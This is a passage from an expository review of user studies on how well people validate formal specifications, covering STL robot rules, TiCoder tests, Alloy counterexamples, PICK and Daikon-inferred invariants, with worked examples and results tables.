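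Because STL formulas describe numerical quantities, a program can also measure the margin by which a robot satisfies a formula. If a robot must stay more than 2 metres from people and comes no closer than 2.5 metres, the margin is half a metre. *SPECOLA* (2026), a tool for evaluating robots in simulation, uses scores of this kind to compare control policies that succeed equally often.

### Claims that people can understand STL

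Researchers have often recommended STL partly because they think people can understand it. *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), for example, says that STL can suit interpretable models because its formulas are easy to convert into natural language. Siu and colleagues quote a simple formula that another group's program had learned from data. In English, it comes to this:

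> If z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491, then v must be at least 3.31 from time 473 to 490. Otherwise, y must be below 10.54 at some moment from time 473 to 491.

The translation is accurate, but a reader can't tell from it which behaviour the rule excludes in practice, or whether anyone would want to exclude it. Siu told MIT News (2023) that researchers confuse a specification having a precise meaning with it being interpretable to humans.

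To find out how often researchers had tested such claims, Siu and colleagues searched the Web of Science database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic along with words like "interpretable". Of the 38 results, 25 claimed that people could interpret formal specifications. Three of the 25 cited social science research in support, but none built that research into its method. None of the 25 had anyone but its own authors try to interpret the specifications. One, by Aasi and colleagues, tried to make learned formulas easier to read by keeping them short, but did not check whether this helped.

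Twenty-five papers from one database is a small sample, but the result is clear. Members of the same laboratory later surveyed explainable AI in general in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025). They found 18,254 papers and read the 253 whose titles or abstracts mentioned testing with people. Of these, 128 reported a human study, which is 0.7% of the 18,254. This is probably a serious undercount, because a paper can include a human study without mentioning it in the abstract. An earlier survey of 300 papers, which Suh and colleagues cite, found that about one in five had evaluated their methods with users.

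### From a formula to an answer

Participants in the capture-the-flag experiment saw a map and a specification for the blue team's plans. They had to choose one of three answers:

- The specification is valid, meaning that every plan it allows wins the game.
- It is invalid because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid because it allows a plan that loses.

To win, blue had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red robots, which never moved. The following made-up item simplifies the task. The blue robot B starts in the bottom left corner, the left column is its home, and a red robot R stands between B and the flag.

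```
Y = 2     .     .     .     .     .
Y = 1     B     .     R     .    Flag
        X = 1 X = 2 X = 3 X = 4 X = 5
```

At each step B can stay where it is or move one square up, down, left or right. It loses if it enters R's square or isn't home with the flag by step 20. The specification is:

```
eventually[0,10] (X = 5 and Y = 1)
and eventually[10,20] (X = 1)
and always[0,10] not (X = 3 and Y = 1)
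```

The first line requires the robot to reach the flag by step 10, and the second requires it to be home at some step from 10 to 20. The third forbids it from entering the red robot's square. A winning plan is easy to find. The robot can move up, travel along the top row, drop onto the flag at step 6 and return the same way, reaching home at step 11.

But the third line applies only until step 10. The robot could instead wait at the flag until then and go straight back along the bottom row, entering R's square at step 12. This plan satisfies all three lines but loses, so the correct answer is "invalid, because it allows a plan that loses".

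Small changes to the time limits produce the other two answers.

| Reach the flag during steps | Avoid R during steps | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | Invalid, a plan can lose |
| 0 to 10 | 0 to 20 | Valid |
| 0 to 5 | 0 to 20 | Invalid, no plan exists |

In the last case, the direct route to the flag takes four steps but goes through R's square, and the way round takes six.

A valid specification could still exclude some winning plans. The valid one in the table, for example, rules out a plan in which the robot reaches the flag at step 12 and gets home in time. The experiment therefore mostly tested whether people could spot an incomplete specification. It did not test whether they noticed when a specification ruled out winning plans, except when it ruled out every plan.

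### How the participants did

Sixty-two adults took part, some from a pool of volunteers from the general public and others who answered emails to formal methods research groups. They learned the rules and the notation, practised with feedback, and then judged 30 items drawn at random from a set of 60. The specifications contained between 17 and 49 symbols.

On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 40% to 50%. That is better than random guessing (33%) but no better than answering "valid" every time (about 50%).

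Some participants must have been much better at the task than others. If everyone had had the same 45% chance of getting each item right, luck alone would have given the scores a standard deviation of about 2.7 items, but the actual figure was 6.1.

Participants were right significantly more often than wrong on valid specifications, but wrong significantly more often than right on invalid ones, which allowed a loss. Both differences were large. Someone guessing among the three options would also get most of the invalid specifications wrong, so that result alone doesn't show that people did worse than chance. But a guesser would get most of the valid ones wrong too, and participants got most of those right. The scores on the valid and invalid halves average about 45%, so if people got 60% of the valid specifications right, they got only about 30% of the invalid ones right. Siu and colleagues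 call this tendency to answer "valid" an affirmation bias, another name for acceptance bias.

The scoring somewhat understates how well participants told valid specifications from invalid ones, because a person who realised that a specification was invalid but picked the wrong reason got no credit. For someone deciding whether to deploy a robot, rejecting an invalid specification would be the safe choice even if the reason was wrong.

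Familiarity with formal methods had a correlation of 0.279 with accuracy, but with only 62 participants, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.49, or from negligible to moderate. Thirteen participants rated their familiarity at 4 or 5 out of 5. Siu and colleagues found no significant difference between these 13 and the other 49 in how often they chose each answer, regardless of whether it was correct. There is therefore no sign that experience reduced the acceptance bias, though a comparison with only 13 experienced people could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

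The 13 people in the familiar group were also very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. This suggests that an expert's confidence is poor evidence that a specification is valid. The other 49 felt slightly surer when they were right, by about an eighth of a standard deviation. A difference that small would be hard to detect among 13 people, so the experiment doesn't show that experts are worse than novices at sensing their own mistakes.

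### Formulas, English and decision trees

Every participant saw specifications in three formats. The first was the raw formula. The second translated each symbol into English, gave each statement its own line and indented the nested parts. The third was a decision tree, which breaks a specification into a series of questions. In a tree for the rule about z, for example, the first question would be whether z stays below 1.69, with one branch for "yes" and another for "no". Researchers in machine learning often describe decision trees as inherently interpretable.

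The format had no significant effect on accuracy. If the answers divided evenly, each format received about 620 answers, so the experiment could have missed a difference of a few percentage points. A large benefit from English or from trees is unlikely, at least for this task. Participants still tended to prefer the English version, and several said it helped to see what the symbols meant. They disagreed most about the trees, which some found the hardest format and others the easiest.

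In my made-up item, the English version of the third line would read "always, from step 0 to step 10, not at X = 3 and Y = 1".

A reader can understand every word of that and still not think of a robot that waits at the flag until step 10. Siu later argued similarly, in an article by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, that natural language and brevity are neither necessary nor sufficient to make a system explainable.

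Complexity had no significant effect either, whether Siu and colleagues measured it by number of symbols or depth of nesting. There was a slight trend towards more errors on more complex specifications, and they suspect that stronger influences masked it. The range of complexity was also narrow, since even the longest specification was no more than a paragraph, which Siu described to MIT News as "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system". The result therefore doesn't suggest that people would cope equally well with ten pages.

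### Why people might lean towards "valid"

Siu and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the acceptance bias. The first is that rejecting a specification may take more mental effort than accepting it, so people who want to save effort accept too many. Wason, who devised the card puzzle, had found in the 1950s that people take longer to process negative information than positive information. The second explanation is status quo bias, a tendency to stick with whatever is already in place.

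The other explanation is that people stop searching too early. The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for settling on the first option that seems good enough. A participant who satisfices finds one plan that meets the specification, sees that it wins and answers "valid". In the item with the red robot, they would find the route along the top row and never consider the bottom one.

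A general reluctance to reject should cause errors on both kinds of invalid specification. Stopping at the first winning plan should cause errors only where a specification allows both wins and losses, because when no plan exists there is nothing to stop at. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped early, since the error rate was particularly high on specifications that allowed a loss.

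Stopping early can't fully explain the low scores, though. A person who read every formula correctly but always stopped at the first winning plan would get all the valid items right, and all the items with no such plan. That person would score more than 50%, but the average participant scored 45%. People must also have made other mistakes, such as misreading the formula or overlooking a route. The researchers did not record how participants searched, so both explanations are only plausible guesses.

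### The same lean in the LTL answers

Siu and colleagues also reanalysed the answers that Greenman and colleagues had collected about whether a given trace satisfied an LTL formula. They compared the answers for traces that satisfied the formula with those for traces that did not.

These participants did better than the capture-the-flag players, which is unsurprising because they had all studied or used LTL, had two options instead of three, and had to check only one trace at a time. They gave significantly more right answers than wrong ones in every case except the violating traces in round 4. In round 2, the students' scores for right and wrong answers also overlapped more when the trace violated the formula.

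This is weak evidence for an acceptance bias. The common misreading of "until" as "weak until" also leads people to accept violating traces, even if they have no general tendency to say "yes". Greenman and colleagues chose their questions to expose misunderstandings, not to make the satisfying and violating traces equally hard. With so few questions, one or two difficult ones could produce the whole difference.

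### Reading skill and planning skill

A similar doubt applies to the capture-the-flag items. The tests compared each person's right and wrong answers, so they account for differences between people, but they don't show that the result would hold for a new set of specifications. If the specifications that allowed a loss happened to have unusually subtle flaws, people would miss them even without an acceptance bias.

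The task also combined reading with planning. To see that no plan exists when the robot has only five steps to reach the flag, a person has to read the time limit correctly and then work out that the way round takes six steps. Someone who understands the formula could still get the route wrong. A control condition could have separated the two skills, for example by asking the same people which of a few finished plans satisfied the specification. Without one, the 45% measures how well people validate specifications but is much weaker evidence of how well they read them.

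Siu and colleagues would probably reply that validation is what matters. They argue that their question is closer to practical use than the earlier ones about single traces, because an operator is more likely to check a robot's rules in advance than to compare individual movements with a formula. This seems right, but an operator could leave much of the planning to a computer. Once somebody has defined winning exactly, a program can search for a losing plan.

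In a 2024 follow-up, Siu and colleagues acknowledge that their question can be treated as a verification problem. They chose an exact goal so that they could mark the answers, and used it to stand in for intents that are hard to write down, such as "watch out for nearby cyclists". They argue that if people struggle with a simple goal, they will probably struggle more with a vague one. That may be true, but people could also do better with a vague goal if they know the setting. A warehouse manager knows from experience how robots go wrong near a loading bay, whereas the participants had no experience of losing this game.

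The participants had little chance to gain that experience. The practice questions taught them the rules, but everyone was still new to the task, even the people from formal methods groups. Siu and colleagues note that such experts usually work with specifications at a higher level and don't practise checking them by hand. The 13 people in the familiar group had rated their own familiarity. The experiment is therefore a reasonable guide to how well newcomers do, but a poor guide to how well an engineer would do after a year of checking the same robot's rules.

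Participants also lost the same small payment whether they wrongly approved a specification or wrongly rejected one. With a real robot, approving a dangerous specification can do far more harm than rejecting a safe one, which might make reviewers more suspicious. Siu and colleagues suggest testing whether people do better when they stand to lose something for each mistake.

They recommend that researchers stop describing formal specifications as inherently interpretable, though they don't conclude that engineers should give up on them. They also propose some ways to help reviewers. One is to show several specifications and ask which is valid, so that a tendency to say "yes" no longer decides the answer. Another is to train people to find ways to break rules, as auditors and quality inspectors do. A third is to show examples of what the robot might do alongside the specification.

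## Whether working through examples helps people find a wrong specification

In 2024 Siu and colleagues, with Isabelle Hurley as first author, tested a version of their last suggestion. They had people draw examples of what a robot might do instead of showing them examples. Teachers call this active learning, which tends to improve students' results in science and engineering courses.

The 55 participants, mostly volunteers from the general public, each judged ten STL specifications of 43 to 97 symbols, about twice as long as those in the capture-the-flag experiment. The robot had 30 steps to reach a goal and lost if it came within one square of a red player. Participants had to decide whether the robot would win on every path the specification allowed.

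One group only had to answer "valid" or "invalid". The other participants had to support each answer with paths that satisfied the specification, either three winning paths for "valid" or one losing path for "invalid". Half of them used a monitor, a program that checks a single path against a formula, which rejected any path that broke the specification. Nobody checked the other half's paths.

| Group | People analysed | Average accuracy | Average time |
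|---|---|---|---|
| Answered directly | 13 | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths, unchecked | 15 | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, checked by the monitor | 15 | 67% | 40 minutes |

The table leaves out eight people who gave up on the task and four who thought aloud. Every group did better than chance, but drawing paths roughly doubled the time and made no significant difference to accuracy. The paper reports an F statistic of 0.0804 with a p-value of 0.453. These don't match, though an F of 0.804 would match that p-value, so the averages are a better guide than the test.

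Because the groups were small, the benefit of checked paths over answering directly is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6 points worse to 16 points better. The scoring also counted slightly against the monitor. People who failed three times in a row to draw an acceptable path could give up and guess, and the researchers marked every such guess wrong. This happened on only eight of 160 questions, so it lowered the group's score by a few points at most. Drawing paths may therefore help a little, but the experiment provides no evidence of a large benefit.

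### How a correct path can support a wrong answer

In the unchecked group, 34% of the paths broke the specification they were supposed to satisfy. Some missed a time limit by one step, and others ignored part of the specification. A few were so short that the person probably wasn't trying. Even with the monitor, people submitted 108 faulty paths out of 506. Someone who misreads a formula will usually write an example that fits the misreading, so an unchecked example is a poor test of the reader's understanding.

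Drawing correct paths did not guarantee a correct answer either. When the specification was invalid, wrong answers came with properly drawn paths more often than right answers did. This makes sense because someone who wrongly answered "valid" had to draw winning paths, and an invalid specification may allow plenty of them. In the made-up capture-the-flag item, a monitor would approve three small variations on the safe route along the top row, and none would reveal the losing route.

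To support the correct answer "invalid", people had to draw a path that satisfied every clause and still lost. Such paths are harder to find, and some people probably answered correctly but drew a losing path that broke a clause, which doesn't show that the specification is invalid.

Drawing paths is also better at correcting needless suspicion of a valid specification than misplaced trust in an invalid one. If a specification is valid, no losing path satisfies it, so a person who wrongly suspects it will fail to find one and may reconsider. A person who wrongly trusts an invalid specification gets no similar prompt to reconsider. Siu and colleagues suspect that drawing paths narrowed people's attention to a few of the many possibilities.

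One participant avoided this by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and wanted to be caught, then checking whether the specification allowed that. The experiment let people choose which kind of path to draw, so requiring everyone to look for a losing path before answering would better test whether examples help.

The monitor did make the work more pleasant. Of the 14 people who complained of confusion or frustration, eight had drawn unchecked paths and only one had used the monitor.

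### Why the scores differ from the capture-the-flag experiment

Participants averaged 65% overall, compared with 45% in 2023, but this time there were two possible answers instead of three. The usual correction for guessing lowers the scores to 30% and 18%, and narrows the gap from 20 points to about 12.

Accuracy also did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications, whereas the capture-the-flag players did much worse on invalid ones. This is only weak evidence that the acceptance bias had gone, partly because the task had changed. In 2024 people no longer had to choose between two kinds of "invalid", although those who drew paths had to support an "invalid" answer with a losing path. Every specification also allowed at least one path, so there was no "no plan exists" category. The 43 people answered ten questions each, which gave less than a quarter as many answers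 as in 2023, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate bias.

Siu and colleagues suggest that software could find the revealing paths and show them to people. For STL, it could look for paths that satisfy the formula by the smallest margin, since these are likely to be edge cases. They did not test this, but other researchers have tested tools that choose examples.

### Tests that settle what the user meant

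Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, studied a tool called TiCoder, which Lahiri helped to develop. A programmer describes a function in English, and a language model writes several candidate programs and several tests. TiCoder runs every test on every program, then asks the programmer about the test that divides the programs most evenly. Its score for a test is

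smaller group ÷ larger group

where one group of programs passes the test and the other fails it. With five programs, a test that splits them two against three scores 0.67, and one that splits them one against four scores 0.25. A test that all five pass scores 0, because it can't help to choose between them. After the programmer answers, TiCoder discards the programs that disagree.

In the user study, fifteen programmers had to find the one correct program among five in each of three tasks, using a different assistant each time. Two of the assistants presented them with two tests before showing the programs.

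| What the assistant asked | Correctness (0 to 1) | Time | Reported mental load (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 | 328 seconds | 45 |
| Whether each test should pass | 0.84 | 284 seconds | 28 |
| What output each test should produce | 0.64 | 254 seconds | 30 |

The rise from 0.40 to 0.84 was statistically significant, but the rise to 0.64 was not. Shortening the list of programs can explain only a little of the gain. Correct answers to the tests removed one or two programs, which would have raised the success rate of a blind guess from 20% to between 25% and 33%. The tests probably also drew attention to edge cases. Several people who were given no tests ran some of the programs themselves but did not think of an input that exposed the bug.

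Participants' answers also depended on how the tool asked its question. In one task, the function had to return the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6], the answer is 0. Everyone agreed when the tool proposed 0, but half the participants answered 3 when it asked them for the output.

This could mean that people recognise a right answer more easily than they produce one. It could also be acceptance bias, and Fakhoury and colleagues concede that people might have accepted 3 if the tool had proposed it. But in another task, everyone rejected both proposed tests, which were wrong. One of those tests treated "Hello_world" as two sequences of lowercase letters, which is perhaps an easier mistake to see.

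A wrong answer has a lasting effect because TiCoder then discards the correct program along with others. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore recommend letting people skip tests they are unsure about. They also report large gains on standard programming problems, but in those experiments the user was simulated by a program that had access to the right answers.

### What Alloy users learned from examples

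In Alloy, a user writes rules about a system, and the tool searches for small instances that obey them and draws each one as a diagram. If the user claims that the rules guarantee some property, Alloy searches for a counterexample. It normally shows whichever instance it finds first. Several researchers had proposed showing the smallest instances first, by analogy with short bug reports. Danas, Nelson and colleagues tested this idea on about 60 students in a logic course in *User Studies of Principled Model Finder Output*.

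The students had modelled a way of freeing computer memory called reference counting. It frees a memory cell when nothing points to the cell any more. It fails when cells point to one another in a ring, because each of them always has something pointing to it. The students had to add a rule banning such rings. These are a common wrong answer and the right one, slightly simplified:

```
m not in m.references      -- no cell points to itself
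m not in m.^references     -- no cell can reach itself by following pointers
```

The smallest counterexample is a single cell that points to itself. Both rules exclude it, so it can't show a student that the first rule is too weak, but a ring of two cells would.

Thirty-five students used a tool that showed only the smallest counterexamples, and 28 of them switched back to ordinary Alloy before finishing. Three of the seven who stayed wrote a correct rule, and three banned only cells that point to themselves. Another 25 students saw the largest counterexamples, which also contained longer rings. Fifteen of them stayed, but only two wrote a correct rule, and five banned only self-pointing cells. Danas and colleagues think the self-pointing arrows stood out in a crowded diagram. So many students switched back that the two groups' success rates are hardly comparable, but it's fairly clear that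 neither kind of example worked well.

Danas and colleagues also tried highlighting the lines of a specification that explain a result. One tool highlighted all the rules that together excluded something, and another highlighted only the rules responsible in the instance on screen. Six of the 35 students with the narrower highlighting chose a repair that would have broken another definition, and none of the 28 with the broader highlighting did. But crowd workers who read the rules in English found the responsible rule more often with the narrower highlighting (54% against 18% for one set of rules, and 73% against 43% for another). The best kind of highlighting may depend on whether a person needs to find a fault or repair it without causing a new one.

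A later experiment from the same university tested whether people should also see what the rules forbid. In *Applying Cognitive Principles to Model-Finding Output*, Dyer, Nelson and colleagues (2022) had 848 crowd workers study diagrams and try to work out the hidden rules behind them. One set of rules concerned a family of blobs at dinner. For example, exactly two blobs had to be cooking, and no blob could have more than one child. Participants then classified eight new diagrams as allowed or forbidden.

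| Rules | Saw allowed diagrams only | One diagram in three was forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Family dinner | 69% | 84% |
| Feeding ritual | 69% | 77% |
| Space travel | 72% | 76% |

Only the gain on the family dinner was statistically significant by itself. Showing three or six allowed diagrams at once, instead of one, made no noticeable difference.

The dinner and the ritual had the same logical structure, with "is the parent of" in one and "is singing to" in the other. Yet among people who saw only allowed diagrams, scores on individual questions differed by as much as 49 points between the two. As in the Hertfordshire experiments, what a rule was about affected how well people reasoned with it.

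Some participants could press a button that turned a forbidden diagram into a nearly identical allowed one. They did worse than the ordinary group on the feeding ritual but had the best average on the more complicated space travel rules, though the differences between groups on those rules were not significant. Six students who thought aloud gave some idea of how the button could help. One flipped between the two diagrams until they realised that a spaceship may stop only at stations that match its transponder's colour. Students who saw forbidden diagrams without a matching allowed one had more trouble telling what was wrong with them.

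A reviewer needs both kinds of example, because allowed ones can reveal an incomplete specification and forbidden ones a false one. To produce useful forbidden diagrams, Dyer and colleagues broke one rule at a time and kept the rest:

rule 1 and … and not (rule i) and … and rule n

Negating a rule to produce an example doesn't work for a rule that the author forgot, because there is nothing to negate. The reviewer would have to notice that an example the specification allows should be forbidden.

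The participants never saw the rules in a formal language, so the experiment measured how well people infer rules from examples, which is only part of reviewing a specification. Sullivan (2023), in *Live Programming for Finite Model Finders*, argues that Alloy users get less from instances than researchers expected because the instances are too far removed from the constraints that produced them. Sullivan proposes an editor that connects instances to constraints as the user writes.

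### Examples that separate one formula from another

Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026) present a tool called PICK in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*. A user describes what they want in English, and a language model proposes several formal versions. PICK then computes examples on which the versions disagree and asks the user to accept or reject each example.

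Suppose the user wants a red light to be on in exactly one state. Two candidate formulas are:

```
A:  eventually (Red and next always (not Red))
B:  (not Red) until (Red and next always (not Red))
```

B is right. A is the mistake that experts kept making in the LTL surveys.

| Trace | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Red is on in state 2 only | Allows it | Allows it |
| Red is never on | Forbids it | Forbids it |
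| Red is on in states 1 and 3 only | Allows it | Forbids it |

Only the last trace distinguishes the formulas, and it is the one PICK would search for. A user who rejects it votes against A without reading either formula. PICK normally eliminates a candidate after two votes against it, so that one careless click isn't enough. If PICK eliminates every candidate, the user has to reword the request.

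Prasad and colleagues tested the tool on regular expressions, which specify sets of strings, and on policies about who may use which files or machines. Crowd workers either chose unaided from a list of candidates or classified PICK's examples with the list visible or hidden. Each column in the table covers 50 people per task.

| Task | Chose from the list unaided | PICK, list visible | PICK, list hidden |
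|---|---|---|---|
| Strings of a's and b's | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| 24-hour times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Calendar dates | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Accounting policy | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Gradebook policy | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Technology policy | 46% | 60% | 64% |

In five of the seven tasks, at least one version of PICK did significantly better than the unaided list. Seeing the formal candidates made no significant difference to people who had examples.

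None of the candidate expressions for calendar dates was correct, so the right answer was to reject them all. Of the 50 people who worked unaided, 19 chose an expression that accepts 31 April and rejects 31 January. The expression is long and looks careful, but checking it against either date would have shown that it was wrong.

The result for dates may overstate how much PICK helps, because its users tend to eliminate every candidate, which counted as a success in that task. In the policy tasks, they did this two to four times as often as people working unaided, even though a correct candidate was available and eliminating them all counted as an error. For a real access policy, that error is still better than approving a policy that lets the wrong people in, since the user at least knows the job isn't finished.

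For LTL, 50 crowd workers who were not expected to know the logic classified traces for three requirements, and PICK led them to the correct formula 56% of the time. In the two earlier studies of misconceptions, people trained in LTL wrote correct formulas for the same requirements 43% and 44% of the time. Most of the crowd workers' advantage came from the "exactly one state" requirement.

The comparison favours PICK's users because they only had to classify traces, with the correct formula already among the candidates, whereas the trained people had to write the formula themselves. The result is good evidence that people can pick out a formula they can't read, but it doesn't show that novices with PICK would review formulas as well as trained people.

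### Invented and computed examples

People used different kinds of examples in the robot experiment and the PICK experiments, which could explain why the results seem to conflict on whether examples help. A person who invents an example tends to think of typical behaviour, which most versions of a specification, right or wrong, treat the same way. In the capture-the-flag item, the ban on the red robot's square should have lasted until step 20 instead of step 10. The route along the top row satisfies both versions. A program comparing the two would produce a path that enters the square between steps 10 and 20, which hardly anyone would approve.

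This is probably the main reason for the different results, but the evidence is indirect. The experiments differed in their notations and participants, and no experiment compared invented examples with computed ones for the same specifications. PICK's unaided group had no examples, so part of the benefit might have come from seeing examples of any kind.

Computing these examples also requires a language in which a program can decide whether two specifications mean the same thing and, if they don't, generate a case that satisfies only one of them. This is possible for regular expressions, for LTL and for access policies of limited size. Fakhoury and colleagues consider it infeasible for general Python programs, so TiCoder depends on whatever tests a language model suggests.

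Comparison also requires at least two versions of the specification. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) obtains them by having several generators translate the same English sentence into temporal logic, then computes the traces that each formula allows or misses relative to the others. But if every generator leaves out the same "always", the formulas will agree on the traces that would expose the mistake, so comparing them will not reveal it. Prasad and colleagues suggest adding candidates that contain known human misconceptions, so that the tool can compare a wrong reading with the right one even when nobody has proposed the wrong one.

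## Judging invariants inferred by program analysis tools

PICK and TiCoder start from a request in English. An older kind of tool starts from a finished program and infers its specification from how it behaves when run. The best known, Daikon, dates from around 1999. Many of the properties it infers are false, so users have to discard them, and several experiments have measured how well people do this.

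### How a tool guesses invariants

Daikon records the values of variables at the start and end of each function while a test suite runs. It fills in about three dozen templates, such as "x equals y", with the variables available at each of those points. It drops any resulting guess that a test run violates and reports most of the rest. Daikon's users call all of these guesses invariants, whether they describe preconditions, postconditions or properties of whole objects.

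Suppose a function `abs` returns the absolute value of a whole number, and the tests call it with −3, 5 and −12. It returns 3, 5 and 12.

| Guess | Does it survive the tests? | Is it true in general? |
|---|---|---|
| result = input | No, because of −3 | No |
| result ≥ 0 | Yes | Yes, for ordinary whole numbers |
| result ≥ 1 | Yes | No, because `abs(0)` is 0 |

Daikon keeps the last guess only because no test used 0. It also hides guesses that follow from others it reports, so a user might see "result ≥ 1" but not the true "result ≥ 0". In Java, even "result ≥ 0" fails for the most negative integer, because its absolute value doesn't fit in the available bits and comes out negative.

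Real test suites leave similar gaps. *Are My Invariants Valid?* (Hellendoorn, Polozov and colleagues, 2019) describes a function that adds a number to a counter. Daikon inferred that the counter is always 0 beforehand, because every test used a fresh counter and added to it once. Experienced developers checked nearly 500 invariants that Daikon inferred for open-source C# projects, and judged 30% valid, 40% incorrect and 30% irrelevant to the function.

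*Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg, 2026) describes a tool that has a language model propose invariants and uses tests only to filter them. Two reviewers judged 50 invariants from this tool and 50 from Daikon, without knowing which tool had produced which. They judged 18% of the new tool's invariants false, compared with 76% of Daikon's. Both reviewers were among the paper's authors, and they still disagreed on 11 of the 100 invariants.

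### The claim that wrong guesses are easy to discard

In *Invariant Inference for Static Checking*, Nimmer and Ernst (2002) asked 41 experienced programmers to annotate small Java classes with contracts and invariants so that they would pass ESC/Java, a checker that looks for run-time errors and warns about annotations it can't verify. Each programmer had up to an hour for each of two classes. Some started with Daikon's guesses already in the code. Others had Houdini, which tests guesses in the background and keeps those that ESC/Java can verify, and a third group had no help.

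Nobody finished the hardest class, a queue. On the other two, programmers succeeded 71% of the time with a tool and 36% without one. Wrong invariants from Daikon did little harm. With the smallest test suites, between 35% and 63% of the invariants it inferred were wrong, depending on the class, but 98% of the programmers' final annotations were correct on the two easier classes, and 88% on the queue. Starting from Daikon's invariants made no significant difference to the share of final annotations that were correct.

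In interviews, most Daikon users said that removing incorrect annotations was easy. Nimmer and Ernst concluded that it is "relatively easy" to decide whether an annotation is correct when the user understands it and sees a warning about it. The warning helps by showing the user where to look.

One false inferred invariant did mislead people. It concerned a class that stores sets as trees, in which each element points to a parent. In the smaller test suites, every parent happened to have a lower index than its child. The textbook diagrams given to the programmers showed the same pattern, so some of them believed the invariant and spent time trying to verify it.

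### Judging invariants without a checker

In *Understanding User Understanding*, Staats, Hong and colleagues (2012) tested people who had no checker. They analysed answers from 30 students in South Korea (11 graduate students at one university and 19 undergraduates at another). Each student received a printout of one of three Java classes: a stack (StackAr), a matrix (Matrix) or a polynomial function (PolyFunction). The stack had 35 statements, and the other two had between 110 and 150.

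The students first studied the code and wrote five invariants of their own. They then marked between 84 and 127 of Daikon's invariants as correct or incorrect. Staats and colleagues had removed the preconditions, because a reader can't tell from the code alone which inputs its author meant to allow. To find the incorrect invariants, they ran many more random tests than Daikon had used, and three of them examined the invariants that no test had violated. The label "correct" is less certain than "incorrect", as in the later experiment by Kaufman and Murali.

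The table shows average accuracy, leaving out invariants that students didn't classify. The last column is the sensitivity, d′, calculated from these averages.

| Students | Class | Correct invariants accepted | Incorrect invariants rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | StackAr | 91% | 56% | 1.5 |
| Graduates | Matrix | 76% | 74% | 1.3 |
| Graduates | PolyFunction | 71% | 46% | 0.5 |
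| Undergraduates | StackAr | 75% | 41% | 0.4 |
| Undergraduates | Matrix | 69% | 60% | 0.8 |
| Undergraduates | PolyFunction | 68% | 55% | 0.6 |

Students therefore misclassified between 9% and 32% of correct invariants on average, and between 26% and 59% of incorrect ones. The paper's introduction gives 39.8% as the worst figure for correct invariants, but its results support 31.7%. In both groups, students did significantly better on correct invariants than on incorrect ones, which is consistent with a bias toward accepting invariants.

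Staats and colleagues had expected people to accept incorrect invariants, but were surprised that they rejected so many correct ones. Of the 85 invariants for the stack, 30 (35%) were incorrect. An average undergraduate would have discarded about 12 of those along with 14 correct ones, and 30% of the remaining invariants would still have been incorrect.

Time pressure may explain some of the errors. Graduates had 60 minutes to classify the invariants and undergraduates had 35, or between 24 and 42 seconds per invariant. Staats and colleagues don't report how long people took, though participants in a pilot understood the classes in about half the time allowed.

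Staats and colleagues say their results contradict the earlier view that judging inferred invariants is relatively easy. The results do contradict it as a general claim, but Nimmer and Ernst were describing people who could see a checker's warnings. The two experiments are compatible if most of the difficulty lies in finding counterexamples, because ESC/Java partly did that for its users.

### What did not predict accuracy

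The undergraduates did no better on the small class than on the larger ones. The difference closest to significance was that they rejected more of the incorrect invariants for the matrix class than for the smaller stack class. Accuracy had correlations of 0.3 or less with the students' grades, years of programming and confidence in understanding invariants, and with the length of an invariant and the number of variables in it.

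These results don't rule out moderate effects. Among 30 people, an observed correlation of 0.3 is compatible with a true correlation between about zero and 0.6. Each class also had only three to seven readers from each university, and individual results varied widely. Individual undergraduates who read the polynomial class rejected between 7% and 86% of its incorrect invariants.

Some invariants were consistently harder than others, and in most cases the people who got the hard ones right were also better overall. Staats and colleagues looked for patterns among the incorrect invariants that more than 80% of readers tended to accept. One example comes from the stack, slightly simplified here:

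```
ensures (topOfStack == -1) <==> (\result == null)

top() {
    if (isEmpty()) return null;
    return theArray[topOfStack];
}
```

Under the postcondition, `top` returns null exactly when the stack is empty. This is incorrect because a program can push null onto the stack and read it back while the stack isn't empty. The code seems to confirm the postcondition because it returns null for an empty stack.

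### Assertions that are true but too weak

An invariant can be true of every run and still be incomplete. Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Validation of Oracle Improvement*, tested whether people notice this. They reused the three classes with 33 master's students and six professional developers. Each person judged six assertions, conditions that a program checks as it runs. Daikon had generated some of the assertions, and people had written the rest.

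Participants had to say whether each assertion was false, incomplete or neither. They had at least five minutes per assertion, far longer than the Korean students had.

| Assertion | Called false | Called incomplete | Called free of defects | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 21% | 28% | 26% | 26% |
| Incomplete | 17% | 27% | 33% | 23% |
| Free of defects | 22% | 18% | 45% | 16% |

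Overall, 29% of answers were right. Excluding "I don't know" answers, 37% were right, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. The most common mistake was to call an incomplete assertion free of defects. People also called an assertion false about as often when it was free of defects as when it was false.

The professionals got 47% of answers right, compared with 25% for the students. They gave few wrong answers because they often said they didn't know. When they did commit to an answer, they were right 17 times out of 26, while the students did no better than guessing. Accuracy correlated with industry experience (0.41) but hardly at all with years of programming. This is the strongest evidence in these experiments that experience helps, though it relies heavily on six people and nine assertions.

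A further experiment tested whether counterexamples help people repair assertions. Twenty-nine other participants, both researchers and freelance developers, received one false and one incomplete assertion about the stack, and knew which was which. Fifteen used OASIs, a tool that searches for a correct run that the assertion rejects. If it finds none, it plants small faults in the program and looks for one that the assertion misses.

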